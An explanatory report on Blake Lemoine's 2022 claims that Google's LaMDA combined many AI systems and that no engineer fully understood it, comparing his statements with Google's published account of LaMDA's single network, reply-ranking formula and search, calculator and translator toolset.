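# The 2022 claim that Google's LaMDA was many AI systems joined together and that no engineer fully understood it

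## The 2022 dispute and what it means to say nobody understands a system

LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications, was a Google system for generating chatbots, which the company announced in May 2021. In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google software engineer, said publicly that LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel, and nearly all the coverage was about that claim. In defending himself, he also made two claims about its engineering. He said that LaMDA was a language model joined to many of Google's other AI systems, and that people did not know how to explain what went on inside it. Documents, code and people can provide evidence about what a machine consists of and who can explain it, but there is no agreed test for whether it feels.

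### From bias testing to dismissal

Lemoine joined Google in 2015 and worked mostly on search and personalisation before he moved to its Responsible AI organisation during the pandemic. Tiku (2022) reported in the Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that Lemoine began talking to LaMDA in the autumn of 2021 to check it for discriminatory or hateful speech. He would change one detail of a prompt and keep the rest the same. In *Can AI Ever Be Sentient?* (2024), a Mind Matters News podcast interview, he gave the example of a story about a man who asks a bank for a loan. He changed the man's age or ethnicity and looked at how LaMDA's ending changed.

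Conversations about religion turned to rights and personhood. In April 2022 Lemoine sent Google executives a document, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), which he and a colleague had edited together from nine conversations in late March. Two senior people at Google looked into the claim and rejected it. Google put him on paid leave on Monday 6 June for breaking its confidentiality policy, and the Post ran Tiku's story on Saturday 11 June. Google dismissed him on 22 July, and Kantrowitz reported it the same day in *Google Fires Blake Lemoine, Engineer Who Called Its AI Sentient* (2022).

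Nearly all the other researchers who responded disagreed with him. *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient' is ridiculous* (Kahn, 2022) collected their replies. Their common argument was that a language model merely predicts patterns in text, and that it produces sentences about loneliness and fear because it has learned from people who write about them. Lemoine replied that the critics were thinking of the wrong kind of system. The week after his dismissal, he said in TechTarget's *Ex-Google engineer Blake Lemoine discusses sentient AI* that he had reached only one hard scientific conclusion, that LaMDA was not the same kind of system as GPT-3 (OpenAI's language model) or Meena (an earlier Google chatbot). He called sentience a working hypothesis.

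The make-up of LaMDA became a public question when Lemoine disputed the critics' premise about what the machine was. Even if he was right, that would not show whether LaMDA had feelings. It is hard to see why a text predictor with a search engine attached should be closer to having them than a text predictor alone.

### Language models and the parts around them

A language model is a program that predicts text. In NPR's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot has a soul*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a sharp critic of Lemoine, compared it to a phone keyboard that suggests "restaurant" after someone types "I want to go to the". A large language model does the same thing at much greater length. It gives a probability to every word or fragment of a word that could come next in a text, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process to build a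 reply. The linguist Emily Bender told Tiku that developers train such models by showing them a great deal of text and having them predict the next word or fill in missing words.

Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit of the network acts on the units after it. When the model predicts badly, the training program adjusts the weights so that the right word would have scored slightly higher. Over many rounds, the weights come to hold what the model has learned, but no engineer wrote any of them and none is labeled. The source code of a language model therefore explains little about what it will write. Lemoine faced this problem in March 2022, when LaMDA generated the claim that anyone who looked into its code would find variables for its emotions. He replied that the code was mostly a network with billions of weights (his guess at the number),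 and that if some of them did correspond to feelings, "we don't know how to find them".

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. It adjusts the model's existing weights to favour a desired kind of output, such as polite conversation. A classifier is a program that sorts its input into classes or scores it, such as an email spam filter. Google used both ideas in LaMDA. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, a news item on the affair, the developers hired people to rate LaMDA's replies for how sensible, specific, interesting and safe they were. They then fine-tuned the model to produce such ratings itself, so the same network both wrote the replies and scored them. The user saw the reply with the highest rating.

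A tool call happens when a model's output goes to another program instead of the user. The model writes a line in an agreed format, such as a search query. The software around the model recognises the format, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues from there. LaMDA could call a search system in this way, and its next output might be an answer or another search. A tool call adds text to the model's input without changing its weights.

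A component is any part of an AI system that engineers can change or switch off separately, such as a model, a filter, a search tool or a ranking step. A composed system is one whose output depends on several components working together. LaMDA's step of choosing the highest-rated reply counts as a component because engineers could have skipped it and shown the user the first reply, even though the same network wrote and rated the replies. The number of components therefore depends partly on how one divides the system. A system described as having many parts could be one network that does several jobs, or dozens of separately trained models that pass results to one another.

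### A claim about composition and a claim about understanding

Lemoine claimed that Google had joined many systems to make LaMDA. In an interview with Mind Matters News, he granted that LaMDA had a large language model but called it one of a great many components. Because this claim is about how LaMDA's parts were connected, ordinary engineering records would settle it, such as design documents, source code and logs of requests between services.

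The name adds to the confusion, because in 2022 people used "LaMDA" for a model, for the system around the model and for the chatbots that system produced. Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* described LaMDA as a research system for generating chatbots. On Lemoine's laptop, Tiku saw a list of different LaMDA models down the side of the chat screen, and he told her that each could take on several personalities. His own document left open how the personality in one conversation related to the larger system. A statement about LaMDA's parts could be false of the model but true of the system around it, so the two sides could disagree while talking about different things. Some onlookers took Lemoine's word. *The Jovian Duck*, a blog post, answered "Fair enough" to his point that LaMDA contained a language model and many other elements.

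The claim about understanding is that nobody could explain the result. Lemoine's position has to be pieced together from scattered remarks that are not all about the same thing. When he wrote that "we" did not know how to find feelings among the weights, he was talking about the inside of a neural network. That difficulty would exist even if LaMDA had been a single network with nothing attached.

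The number of parts in a system does not by itself determine how well people understand it. A payroll system may have hundreds of components, yet a clerk can trace every figure on a payslip to its source. A bare language model is a single component, but its developers may be unable to explain why it chose one word over another. Proof that LaMDA had many parts would therefore not show that nobody understood it, and a complete list of those parts would not show that anybody could explain a given reply. Joining components can still make a system harder to understand, because components that work as expected in separate tests may do something unexpected when the output of one becomes the input of another. Showing that this happened in a particular system requires separate evidence.

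Both claims are worth examining whether or not LaMDA was sentient. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, read a short version of Lemoine's document and saw a computer program, not a person. But she told Tiku that developers should be able to trace a system's output back to its input, to answer questions about bias and behaviour as well as sentience.

### Four readings of "nobody understands it"

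Applied to LaMDA, the sentence "nobody understood it" can mean any of these:

- Lemoine did not know how it worked.
- No single engineer knew everything about it.
- Google's engineers together did not know.
- Nobody could have found out.

For example, a web shop might quote nine days to deliver a kettle to a flat two streets from its own warehouse. When the customer rings the helpdesk, the person who answers sees the same nine days on her screen and doesn't know why. The customer can't infer from this whether anyone else in the company knows.

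Suppose the address team knows that its lookup leaves the house number blank for new buildings. The team that works with the courier knows that the courier puts every parcel without a house number on a weekly van. Neither team knows the other's fact, so no single engineer can explain the nine days, but one engineer from each team could explain them together in five minutes.

Suppose instead that the blank house numbers came from a batch of map data the shop bought last month, and nobody has noticed. The staff can't explain the quote by pooling everything they know, but they can find the cause by running the order again with the old map data and seeing the quote drop to one day.

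The strongest reading applies only when nobody can work out the answer. The shop might have kept neither the order nor the old map data, so nobody can run the calculation again. Or the courier's quote may come from a neural network, and nobody has a method for explaining why its weights produce a quote of nine days for this address. Better record-keeping can prevent the first problem, but the second requires research.

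The helpdesk screen looks the same in all these cases. A person at the edge of a system who finds it baffling knows only that he doesn't understand it himself, and he cannot tell from the screen which of the four statements is true.

If every statement in the list is about explaining the same thing, each implies the ones above it and none implies the ones below. If nobody could have found out, then Google's engineers together did not know, so no single engineer knew, including Lemoine. The thing being explained has to stay the same because an engineer may know exactly which model served a conversation and be unable to say why that model wrote that it was afraid of being turned off. People who argue about whether "Google understood LaMDA" can easily be talking about different things, with one side meaning which model was running and the other meaning why it wrote what it did.

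The evidence for the weakest reading comes from Lemoine himself. He told NPR that he did not know what LaMDA was doing when it claimed to meditate, because he had "never had access to those parts of the system". He made a more telling admission in his document's note on method. He and his colleague had talked to a persona labeled "OG LaMDA", and he did not know which models were connected to it at the time because the chat page hid them. He named a co-worker as a good person to ask, so he believed that someone else at Google could tell him.

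It is very likely true that no single engineer knew everything about LaMDA, but this is unsurprising because large software projects divide the work. Lemoine told Mind Matters News that a safety team looked at whether LaMDA would give out dangerous advice, while he looked at bias.

Showing that Google's engineers collectively did not fully understand LaMDA would require testimony from the teams that built its parts, or a record of those teams trying and failing to explain some of its behaviour. One tester's puzzlement, even if honest, is not enough to show this.

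Lemoine's remark about the weights comes closest to the idea that nobody could have found out, but it concerns feelings and the methods that existed in 2022. He does not seem to have held the stronger view, since he told TechTarget that he wanted Google to study LaMDA with the tools of psychology and cognitive science. Lost records were probably not the obstacle either, at least for the words of the conversations. In his document, he gives the hours on 28 and 30 March 2022 within which the conversations should appear in Google's logs, and he invites colleagues with access to check. Explaining any particular reply would also require a record of what each component did during those hours, which Google may or may not have kept.

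## 2020 to May 2022: what Google published about how LaMDA worked

In January 2022, almost five months before Lemoine's claims reached the press, Google researchers published a detailed technical account of LaMDA. It describes a single neural network that did several jobs, plus a search system, a calculator and a translator that the network could use. The account covers the original LaMDA, but Lemoine says he interviewed its successor, LaMDA 2.

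### Meena, the chatbot before LaMDA

People who built chatbots in 2020 had two main options. They could connect a language model to hand-made components, such as rules, a store of facts and a program that managed the conversation, or they could make a single neural network bigger. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena, a Google chatbot built the second way. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and Google trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversation.

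Meena's replies came from a procedure called sample-and-rank. The software had the network write 20 replies to the same message, choosing each word by weighted random selection so that the replies differed. It then showed the user the reply the network gave the highest probability. In one example, the question was "Why do you like the ocean?" and the top-ranked reply was a short one about open water with nothing in it. The second-ranked reply mentioned snorkelling, a move to Hawaii and a college course in marine biology. Meena had learned to write like people on social media, many of whom have lives like that.

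Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The average of those two percentages was 72% for Meena's network alone and 86% for people. Two chatbots with hand-built frameworks scored lower, Mitsuku at 56% and XiaoIce at 31%, although Adiwardana and colleagues point out that XiaoIce was built to keep users coming back, which the test didn't measure. The researchers concluded that one large network could hold a good conversation without other components. Their best version, however, added a filter on the replies and used better sampling settings, which together raised Meena's score to 79%.

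LaMDA had a good deal in common with Meena, though Lemoine told TechTarget that they were not the same kind of system. LaMDA 2 was developed from Meena, according to *Google Launches AI Test Kitchen for LaMDA Conversational AI* (2022), a Voicebot news item. Before fine-tuning, the LaMDA network also used Meena's sample-and-rank procedure. But LaMDA was far larger, and Google gave it learned ratings and outside tools.

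### The network and its training

Google announced LaMDA at its developer conference in May 2021. Its blog post, *LaMDA*, described it as a "research breakthrough". Chief executive Sundar Pichai showed it holding conversations as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI model LaMDA could become Assistant 2.0*. The following January, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) gave the technical details in a research paper, and Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) in a blog post, both titled *LaMDA*.

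LaMDA was a decoder-only Transformer. A Transformer is a neural network in which each layer updates the representation of every word using other words in the text. A decoder-only Transformer uses only earlier words to update each word's representation, which suits a program that writes from left to right. The largest LaMDA had 64 layers and 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many parameters as Meena. The researchers also trained versions with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters to find out how much size affected performance.

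LaMDA's training text contained 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times as many as Meena's. It included 1.12 billion dialogues as well as ordinary web documents, and over 90% of it was in English. The software split this text into 2.81 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Training the largest network took 57.7 days on 1,024 of Google's TPU-v3 chips. Thoppilan and colleagues worked out the total computation like this:

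1,024 chips × 123 trillion operations per second × 0.565 × 57.7 days = 3.55 × 10²³ operations

The 0.565 is the fraction of the chips' capacity that the training used. Their figure for GPT-3 is 3.14 × 10²³, so LaMDA took about 13% more computation, although GPT-3 was larger, with 175 billion parameters.

At this stage the network could chat, but not very safely. When the researchers asked it which essential oils to use for a kidney infection, it answered only "Uranium", but after fine-tuning it recommended seeing a doctor.

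### How LaMDA chose a reply

To teach the network to rate its own replies, Google had crowdworkers hold 6,400 conversations with LaMDA. Other crowdworkers marked each reply as sensible, specific or interesting. If someone says "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" is sensible but not specific, because it would fit thousands of other conversations. (The paper gives 121,000 turns for these conversations in one place and 61,000 in another, perhaps because the lower figure counts only LaMDA's half.)

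Google used about 8,000 more conversations to fine-tune LaMDA for safety. Some participants tried to provoke bad replies, and raters checked what LaMDA said against a list of rules on subjects including medical advice, slurs and conspiracy theories. They labeled 48,348 replies and found 41,810 safe. All the fine-tuning data together came to less than 0.001% of the text from the first round of training.

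The researchers turned these ratings into text so that the network could learn them the same way it had learned everything else. In one example, the message "What's up?" and the reply "not much" were followed by the name of a quality and a score, which was 1 for sensible and 0 for interesting. To rate a new reply, the software added the name of a quality to the end of it. The rating was the probability that the network gave to the desired score as the next piece of text.

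When a user sends a message, the software passes the conversation so far to the network, which writes several candidate replies. Thoppilan and colleagues give a number only for the network before fine-tuning, which wrote 16. For the finished system, Cheng and Thoppilan write "several". The software then gets a safety rating for each candidate and discards any that fall below a threshold. It ranks the remaining candidates for quality with this formula:

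3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is a probability between 0 and 1, so the highest possible score is 5. For example, a candidate with probabilities of 0.95 for sensible, 0.4 for specific and 0.2 for interesting scores 2.85 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 3.45. A second candidate with 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 scores 2.1 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 3.3, so it ranks lower. If the three qualities counted equally, the second candidate would rank higher, by 1.9 to 1.55. The researchers counted sensibleness three times because this worked well on all their measures.

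The user sees only the top candidate. The description of the procedure omits the safety threshold and what happens if every candidate fails.

Raters were to mark a reply as interesting if it was likely to "catch someone's attention" or "arouse their curiosity". A chatbot's remark about its own fears would probably do both. The ranking step may therefore have favoured the kind of sentence that impressed Lemoine, but this is a guess without the scores for his conversations.

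### One network in several roles

In the paper, the researchers use several names for one network with one set of weights, which can suggest a group of models. They call it the base model when it drafts replies, the research model when it checks them and a discriminator, or classifier, when it rates them. Thoppilan and colleagues write that LaMDA uses "a single model to perform multiple tasks", and Cheng and Thoppilan call it "a single multi-task model".

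Rating a reply took little extra compute because the same network had written it. The network had already processed the conversation and the reply, so a rating required only a few more tokens. A separate classifier would have had to process the whole conversation again.

The paper is less clear in its review of earlier research, which says that LaMDA's safety method follows work that trained "separate layers" to detect unsafe text. A reader could take this to mean that LaMDA had extra layers for the job. The section on how Google built LaMDA is more specific and deserves more weight. The same network wrote the replies and classified their safety, so the two functions don't count as two AI systems.

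Google seems to have switched off the safety filter when it collected the safety data, since it warned participants in the instructions that the chatbot had no safety filters active. In the finished LaMDA, however, switching off the filter would not have removed all the effects of the ratings, because they affected how the network wrote as well as which reply the user saw. The researchers had also used the ratings to pick 800,000 good turns out of 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the original training text, and had then trained the network further on those.

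One network could also produce many chatbots. To make LaMDA play Mount Everest without changing its weights, the researchers started the conversation with a single greeting in which the mountain introduced itself and invited questions. For a chatbot that recommended music, they used a longer opening and had the software rank replies with YouTube links higher. The list of LaMDA models that Tiku saw on Lemoine's laptop could have been a list of separately trained networks or of different openings for the same network.

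Researchers across Google also used LaMDA's pre-trained network in studies of program synthesis, style transfer and other subjects, as Cheng and Thoppilan mention. A Google employee could easily have come across LaMDA in connection with many projects, but using LaMDA did not make a project part of it.

### The toolset

The search system, calculator and translator were separate from the network. Thoppilan and colleagues call the three together the toolset. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), an academic paper on whether language models can be conscious, describes the toolset as a "further module" for information that the network does not hold.

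The toolset takes one line of text and tries it on every tool. For "135+7721", the calculator returns 7856. For "hello in French", the translator returns "Bonjour". For a question about the age of the tennis player Rafael Nadal, the search system returns his name and the number 35. The search system can also return short extracts from web pages with their addresses. A tool that can't parse the line returns nothing. The toolset joins the results, with the calculator's first and the search system's last, and passes the text to the network.

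Thoppilan and colleagues wanted the toolset because a network's knowledge goes out of date. Other researchers had proposed to keep training the network as the facts changed, but Thoppilan's team thought it might be difficult to find enough data for this, or to build a network with enough capacity, since a user might ask about anything. Instead, they had the network use the toolset to look things up.

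It learned to do this by imitating people. Crowdworkers read LaMDA's replies, used the same tools to research any claims that needed checking and rewrote the replies to match what they found. The researchers then trained the network on about 40,000 turns of this material.

In the finished system, the network first drafts a reply. The software feeds the draft and the conversation back to the network, which produces a new line starting with a code for either the toolset or the user. A line for the toolset is a tool call, and once the results are in, the network produces another line, which may be another query. The loop ends when a line starts with the user code. No hand-written rule determines when to search, but the software limits the number of rounds so the loop can't run forever. The limit was four in the paper's main example.

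In that example, the user asked LaMDA what it thought of the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne's work. The network's draft reply, which did not go to the user, praised the sculptures, expressed a preference for the later ones and claimed that Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró. That last claim was almost certainly false, because Miró worked from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s.

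Next, the network sent the toolset the query "Miró and Gascoigne". The toolset returned an extract from a gallery's website about how Gascoigne had come to art late in life. The network sent the same query again and got the next result, which mentioned that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture. The network's final reply to the user described her life as inspiring, mentioned the flower arrangement and gave a link to the gallery, but left out Miró.

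Thoppilan and colleagues explain that the network replaced the claim about Miró because the search results contained no evidence for it. That is plausible, since neither extract mentions him. But the reply also dropped the preference for Gascoigne's later work, an opinion that needed no evidence. The log records the text that went in and out at every step, so an engineer can tell where the flower arrangement came from, but still has to guess why the network kept one part of the draft and dropped another. Users can tell even less, because they don't usually see the drafts and queries.

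The researchers also told crowdworkers not to research claims LaMDA made about the persona it was improvising. The paper's example is "I baked three cakes last week". LaMDA's statement to Lemoine that it meditated was the same sort of claim. If the version he used was trained according to these instructions, it had learned not to look such claims up.

A composed system can also make mistakes when each of its tools works. In one published conversation, LaMDA correctly added 1,736,271 and 284,617,183. The user then asked how many apples would be left from 184,624 after giving 18,371 to Ben. LaMDA answered 164,292, but the right answer is 166,253. When the user reworded the question, LaMDA answered that 6 apples would be left and linked to a homework website. The calculator could presumably have done the subtraction. Perhaps the network never sent it, sent it in a form the calculator couldn't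 parse, or didn't use the result. The published conversation leaves out any queries to the calculator, so a reader can't tell which of these happened, though someone at Google with the full log probably could.

### How LaMDA did in tests

The researchers tested the network before and after fine-tuning. Crowdworkers rated the replies, and a rating counted only if enough raters agreed.

| What they measured | Test material | Raters per reply | Result after fine-tuning |
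|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (sensible, specific, interesting) | 1,477 short conversations | 5, of whom at least 3 had to agree | 92.3% of replies sensible |
| Safety | 1,458 turns from conversations meant to provoke bad replies | 3, of whom at least 2 had to agree on each rule | Higher than before, but below human level |
| Groundedness | 784 turns of conversation on many topics | 3, by majority | 73.2% |

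Groundedness is the share of replies making claims about the outside world in which a known source supports those claims. A grounded reply can still be false if the source is wrong. LaMDA gave a web address in 65% of the replies that called for one.

Thoppilan and colleagues show the scores from before fine-tuning mainly as points on charts. They report that fine-tuning improved quality, safety and groundedness at every network size. Making the network larger improved quality and, to a lesser extent, groundedness, but did little for safety without fine-tuning. They attribute this to the first round of training, which rewards a network only for predicting text that contains both safe and unsafe examples.

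Thoppilan and colleagues report how the chatbots with roles performed before and after fine-tuning. The share of replies that raters found helpful rose from 18% to 65% for the Mount Everest chatbot and from 31% to 57% for the music chatbot. Staying in character improved much less, from 85% to 91% for Everest and from 84% to 89% for music, so the network could already play a role fairly well before fine-tuning. The Everest chatbot sometimes slipped and talked about the mountain in the third person, which they attribute to the training text, most of which comes from people talking as people.

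The fine-tuned network scored higher than crowdworkers for interesting replies, but the researchers acknowledge that the crowdworkers had little training and no incentive to be interesting, which weakens the comparison. The network still scored far below crowdworkers who could use the search tools on groundedness.

The published tests include some ablations, which remove part of a system to measure what it contributed. The researchers compared the largest network before any fine-tuning, after fine-tuning for quality and safety, and after further fine-tuning to use the toolset. All the scores improved noticeably at the quality and safety stage, and groundedness improved again at the toolset stage.

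These comparisons show what each stage of training achieved, but not what each component did in the finished system, because several things changed at once. The quality and safety stage gave LaMDA its ratings, filter and ranking formula, and also retrained the network on the 800,000 selected turns. The improvement could have come from any of these or from several together. The researchers could have separated them by keeping the final weights and switching off the filter alone, then the ranking alone, then each tool, but their results sections do not include such tests. They did measure how crowdworkers performed with and without the search tools, but did not run the same comparison on the finished LaMDA.

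### What the paper left out and what changed in LaMDA 2

In one of the paper's examples, LaMDA gave the price of Ford shares, which was correct at the time according to the caption. In another, it gave the day's weather in San Francisco. The search system must therefore have had access to recent information, but the paper's description of the toolset doesn't cover how often Google updated that information or whether the system was the same as the public Google Search. The paper also describes the tools only by the text that goes in and the text that comes out. A search engine or a translator may well contain neural networks of its own, which would add to the number of AI systems behind a LaMDA reply.

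Google's setup for its own staff is harder to work out. Thoppilan and colleagues write that the version they describe is "not the final version of LaMDA" but a recipe for making LaMDAs, from which Google could eventually develop versions for particular products. Engineers could change the safety threshold, the limit on searches, the opening lines or the ranking rules without retraining the network, and they sometimes did, as with the music chatbot. The recipe alone is therefore not enough to determine which settings and tools were behind the chat page that Lemoine used in March 2022.

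Google announced LaMDA 2 in May 2022, about six weeks after the conversations in Lemoine's document. In the Portuguese version of its conference announcement, Google (2022) introduced LaMDA as its "conversational AI model", in the singular. The trade press described the new version in general terms. BigDATAwire's *Google Debuts LaMDA 2 Conversational AI System and AI Test Kitchen* (2022) called it a more finely tuned version of the original, and Voicebot's *Google Demos New Conversational AI Model and Opens AI Test Kitchen* (2022) credited the improvement to feedback from thousands of users.

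People outside Google could try LaMDA 2 through an app called AI Test Kitchen. Android Central's *Google's AI Test Kitchen lets you teach its AI better conversational skills* (2022) reported that the app had three demonstrations, called List It, Imagine It and Talk About It, and that Google was letting users in gradually. In a demonstration about gardening, the app suggested plants for people without much space. These narrow, supervised tasks were very different from the open conversations about souls and rights that Lemoine had been having on the internal page.

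Pichai said that Google would use what it learned from the app in future versions of LaMDA, according to Engadget's *Google's AI Test Kitchen lets you experiment with its natural language model* (2022). In the process he described, people try one version, Google studies their feedback, and engineers build the next. This does not require LaMDA's weights to change during a conversation.

"More finely tuned" could mean that Google had trained the same network on more ratings, or that it had used a new network, different filters or extra tools. The January paper came out before LaMDA 2, so it doesn't show which. It is good evidence about the system Lemoine talked to only to the extent that Google was still building LaMDA the same way in March.

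## June 2022 to 2023: what Blake Lemoine said LaMDA was made of

Google's January 2022 paper describes LaMDA as one neural network that could use three outside tools, but Lemoine described something much bigger. In April 2022 he called it a system that generates characters for conversation. By March 2023 he was calling it the whole of Google's AI with a language model at the front, and that August he described it as Google's earlier chatbot plus "a few more components". He made most of these statements in answer to interviewers, so he rarely defined his terms, and some of the statements are hard to reconcile.

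### From a maker of chatbots to all of Google

Lemoine gave his earliest and most careful account at the end of the document he sent to executives in April 2022. He wrote that LaMDA "generates personas through which it talks to users". A persona is a character that the chatbot plays. He added that engineers could tune the personas, but that much of a persona took shape during the conversation. He and his colleague had noticed that some traits changed from one conversation to the next while others stayed the same. The document does not mention Meena, Google Maps, YouTube or any other system inside LaMDA. He may have left out the engineering because the document was about sentience, but he was writing for the people best placed to correct him.

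He made a similar point publicly in June, in a post on the blogging site Medium, where he described LaMDA as a system for generating chatbots and as a "hive mind". By "hive mind" he seems to have meant the collection of chatbots that LaMDA could produce. Readers who have seen his later interviews could easily take the phrase to mean a collection of Google products, which is a different claim.

That larger claim came within days. As ZDNet's *Sentient?* noted, Lemoine gave an interview to Steven Levy of Wired to explain his view and defend it from criticism. In the interview, which Wired published on 17 June 2022, he went through the steps by which Google had put LaMDA together:

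- It started with Meena as the first component.
- It trained the system with AlphaStar, a program from Google's sister company DeepMind that had learned to play the video game StarCraft II.
- It brought in Pathways, a Google project for training large networks, to make the system more efficient.
- It then attached every Google AI system that it could find a way to attach.

LaMDA could query these systems live, he said, and update its model as it did so.

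This statement differs from the ones about personas because a single network can generate any number of personas but can't be every AI system at Google. Google's researchers, for example, got LaMDA to speak as Mount Everest by giving it one line of greeting.

The week after Google dismissed him, Lemoine told TechTarget that LaMDA had Meena "inside of it as one of its components". He considered Meena comparable to GPT-3, so by his account LaMDA was something like GPT-3 with other things added. He also said that LaMDA had remembered him between conversations and had made plans with him. Their last conversation was the fourth in a series of guided meditation lessons. A language model works only from its weights and the text in its input, so an earlier conversation can affect a later one only if software saves some of it and adds it to the new input, or if a training program changes the weights.

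His broadest statement comes from a podcast conversation with Robert J. Marks, who directs the Walter Bradley Center for Natural & Artificial Intelligence. The February 2024 transcript is of a repeat, which Mind Matters News introduced as a return to an earlier conversation. The conversation first aired in March 2023 as Mind Matters' *A Chat with Blake Lemoine on Google and AI Sentience* (2023), and Mind Matters' *Blake Lemoine and the LaMDA Question* continued it a week later. Marks says in his introduction that he had met Lemoine at a recent COSM conference, and COSM places Lemoine's appearance there in 2022, so they probably recorded the conversation between that conference and March 2023. Lemoine said other things on the subject afterwards, although the 2024 date makes this statement look like his last word.

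Marks asked how LaMDA could get lonely when nobody was using it and no computer was doing calculations. According to Mind Matters, Lemoine replied that LaMDA was always computing because it "comprises all of Google's artificial intelligence". He named the indexer that catalogues web pages for search, the software that recognises scenes in YouTube videos, and the route-finding in Google Maps. He said Google had "stitched" all of these together, with a large language model as the front end, the part that users deal with. When Marks asked what would happen if the program stopped running, Lemoine said they would have to "power down all of Google" to find out.

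He also told Marks that LaMDA's training never stopped. He said LaMDA used both batch learning, in which engineers collect data and train the network on it in one go, and online learning, in which the weights change while people are using the system. LaMDA's abilities would suffer, according to Lemoine, if Google stopped the training.

In late April he told Futurism that the most sophisticated system he had used at Google was "heavily multimodal", meaning it took in images and sounds as well as text. He said it also had access to the Google Books API and to "essentially every API backend that Google had". An API lets one program send requests to another.

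It isn't clear that this system was LaMDA. Lemoine brought it up as an example of what Google had invented while it was making the technology behind Bard, its new public chatbot, safe enough to release. But he also said it was the system that had made him think "this thing's awake", which sounds like LaMDA. Fortune (2023) set his remarks beside Pichai's comment that Bard ran on a "lightweight and efficient version of LaMDA". Both men agree that Google had something more powerful than Bard, but Pichai was talking about the size of a model, not which Google services it could use.

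In an August 2023 essay, Lemoine called Meena "an earlier version of LaMDA" and wrote that a few more components had somehow produced a "spark of identity" that Meena lacked (YES! Magazine, 2023). Meena could be both an earlier version of LaMDA and a part of it if LaMDA was built by adding to Meena. It is harder to see how "a few more components" could include all of Google's AI.

### Ten claims to check

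Lemoine's statements contain at least ten claims about engineering that somebody with the right records could check.

| No. | Claim | Where he made it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | LaMDA is a system that generates chatbots, not a single chatbot. | Lemoine's document, April 2022; Medium, June 2022; Mind Matters, March 2023 |
| 2 | Meena is a component of LaMDA. | Wired, June 2022; TechTarget, July 2022 |
| 3 | Google used AlphaStar to train LaMDA. | Wired, June 2022 |
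| 4 | Google used Pathways to make LaMDA more efficient. | Wired, June 2022 |
| 5 | Google connected all its AI systems to LaMDA, or all that it could. | Wired, June 2022; Mind Matters, March 2023; in a similar form, Futurism, April 2023 |
| 6 | LaMDA can query those systems during a conversation. | Wired, June 2022 |
| 7 | LaMDA's model changes while people are using it. | Wired, June 2022; Mind Matters, March 2023 |
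| 8 | LaMDA remembers people from one conversation to the next. | TechTarget, July 2022 |
| 9 | LaMDA has a component for working out the purpose of a conversation. | Mind Matters, March 2023 |
| 10 | Google had a system that took in text, images and sounds and could use nearly all its services. | Futurism, April 2023 |

The "hive mind" isn't in the table because no design document could show whether a set of chatbots amounts to a mind.

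Several of the claims could be true in one sense and false in another. Claim 2, that Meena is "inside" LaMDA, could mean that LaMDA passes messages to a working copy of Meena and uses the answers. LaMDA would then be two AI systems joined together. But Google might instead have started LaMDA's training from Meena's weights, reused some of Meena's code, or given the same team the job of building a bigger chatbot. An engineer might still loosely say that LaMDA has Meena in it, even though the two systems would not be joined together.

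Claims 3 and 4 are about how Google built LaMDA, so they could be true even if neither AlphaStar nor Pathways was running when Lemoine typed his questions. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, so the program itself would be of little use for conversation. The method used to train it might be more useful, because reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and gets a reward when they work, can be applied to dialogue as well as games. Lemoine may have meant that Google borrowed this method. If so, "AlphaStar" is a misleading name for it, the kind of mistake people make when they repeat a technical conversation from memory.

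Claim 5 changed the most. Lemoine told Wired that Google had attached every system it could, which allows for some that it couldn't. He told Marks that it had attached all of its AI and "every single backend", and told Futurism that it was "essentially every" one. He also implied to Marks that LaMDA could not do everything Google's software could. When Marks imagined LaMDA looking up a lawyer on the web and emailing him, Lemoine replied, "If Google allowed LaMDA to send emails, it might have", according to Mind Matters News.

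Using a service is also different from containing it. A restaurant's website might show a Google map by sending requests to Google Maps, but Google Maps is not part of the restaurant and will keep working if the restaurant closes. Even if LaMDA had been connected in this way to every Google product, it would not follow that Google's web indexer was part of LaMDA. Someone could switch off the language model without shutting down the company or the services it used.

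Lemoine does not always seem to have had the enormous version of LaMDA in mind. When Marks asked what would happen if someone copied LaMDA 2 to a new computer, Lemoine said there would be two sentient entities, very alike at first, which would slowly diverge as they had different experiences. He didn't object that the new computer would need to hold the web index and all of Google Maps. Perhaps he was thinking only of the language model, or of one chatbot. Shortly before, he had warned Marks that it was easy to confuse the chatbots with the system that generates them.

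In claim 7, "update" could mean a change to LaMDA's weights or just new text in its input. Suppose a woman tells LaMDA that her dog is called Biscuit, and ten minutes later it uses the name. This shows only that her earlier message is still in the input. If the weights had changed, the name might also turn up in a stranger's conversation the next day, with none of her text in the input. Lemoine plainly meant changes to the weights when he told Marks about online learning, but his comment to Wired could mean either.

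Lemoine gave Futurism a more ordinary account, saying that the conversations people have with chatbots today are the data the systems will "learn from tomorrow". Engineers can do this by collecting logs and retraining the network every few months. In his own work on bias, he noted LaMDA's problematic outputs and passed them to the team building the system, who could then correct the data or the training goal and retrain. In both cases, as with the feedback from AI Test Kitchen, the weights would change between versions and not during a conversation.

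Claim 8 rests on what Lemoine saw in the chat window. In the public version of the interview, Lemoine said that he and his colleague had held it over several sessions because of "technical limitations", which he didn't describe. At one point, LaMDA suggests going back to "a previous conversation we had" about how two people can understand the same thing differently. This might be a memory, or it might be the kind of sentence people write in conversations, which LaMDA could produce because it had trained on over a billion of them. To tell the difference, one would have to find the earlier conversation and check whether LaMDA could give details from it that Lemoine had not just supplied.

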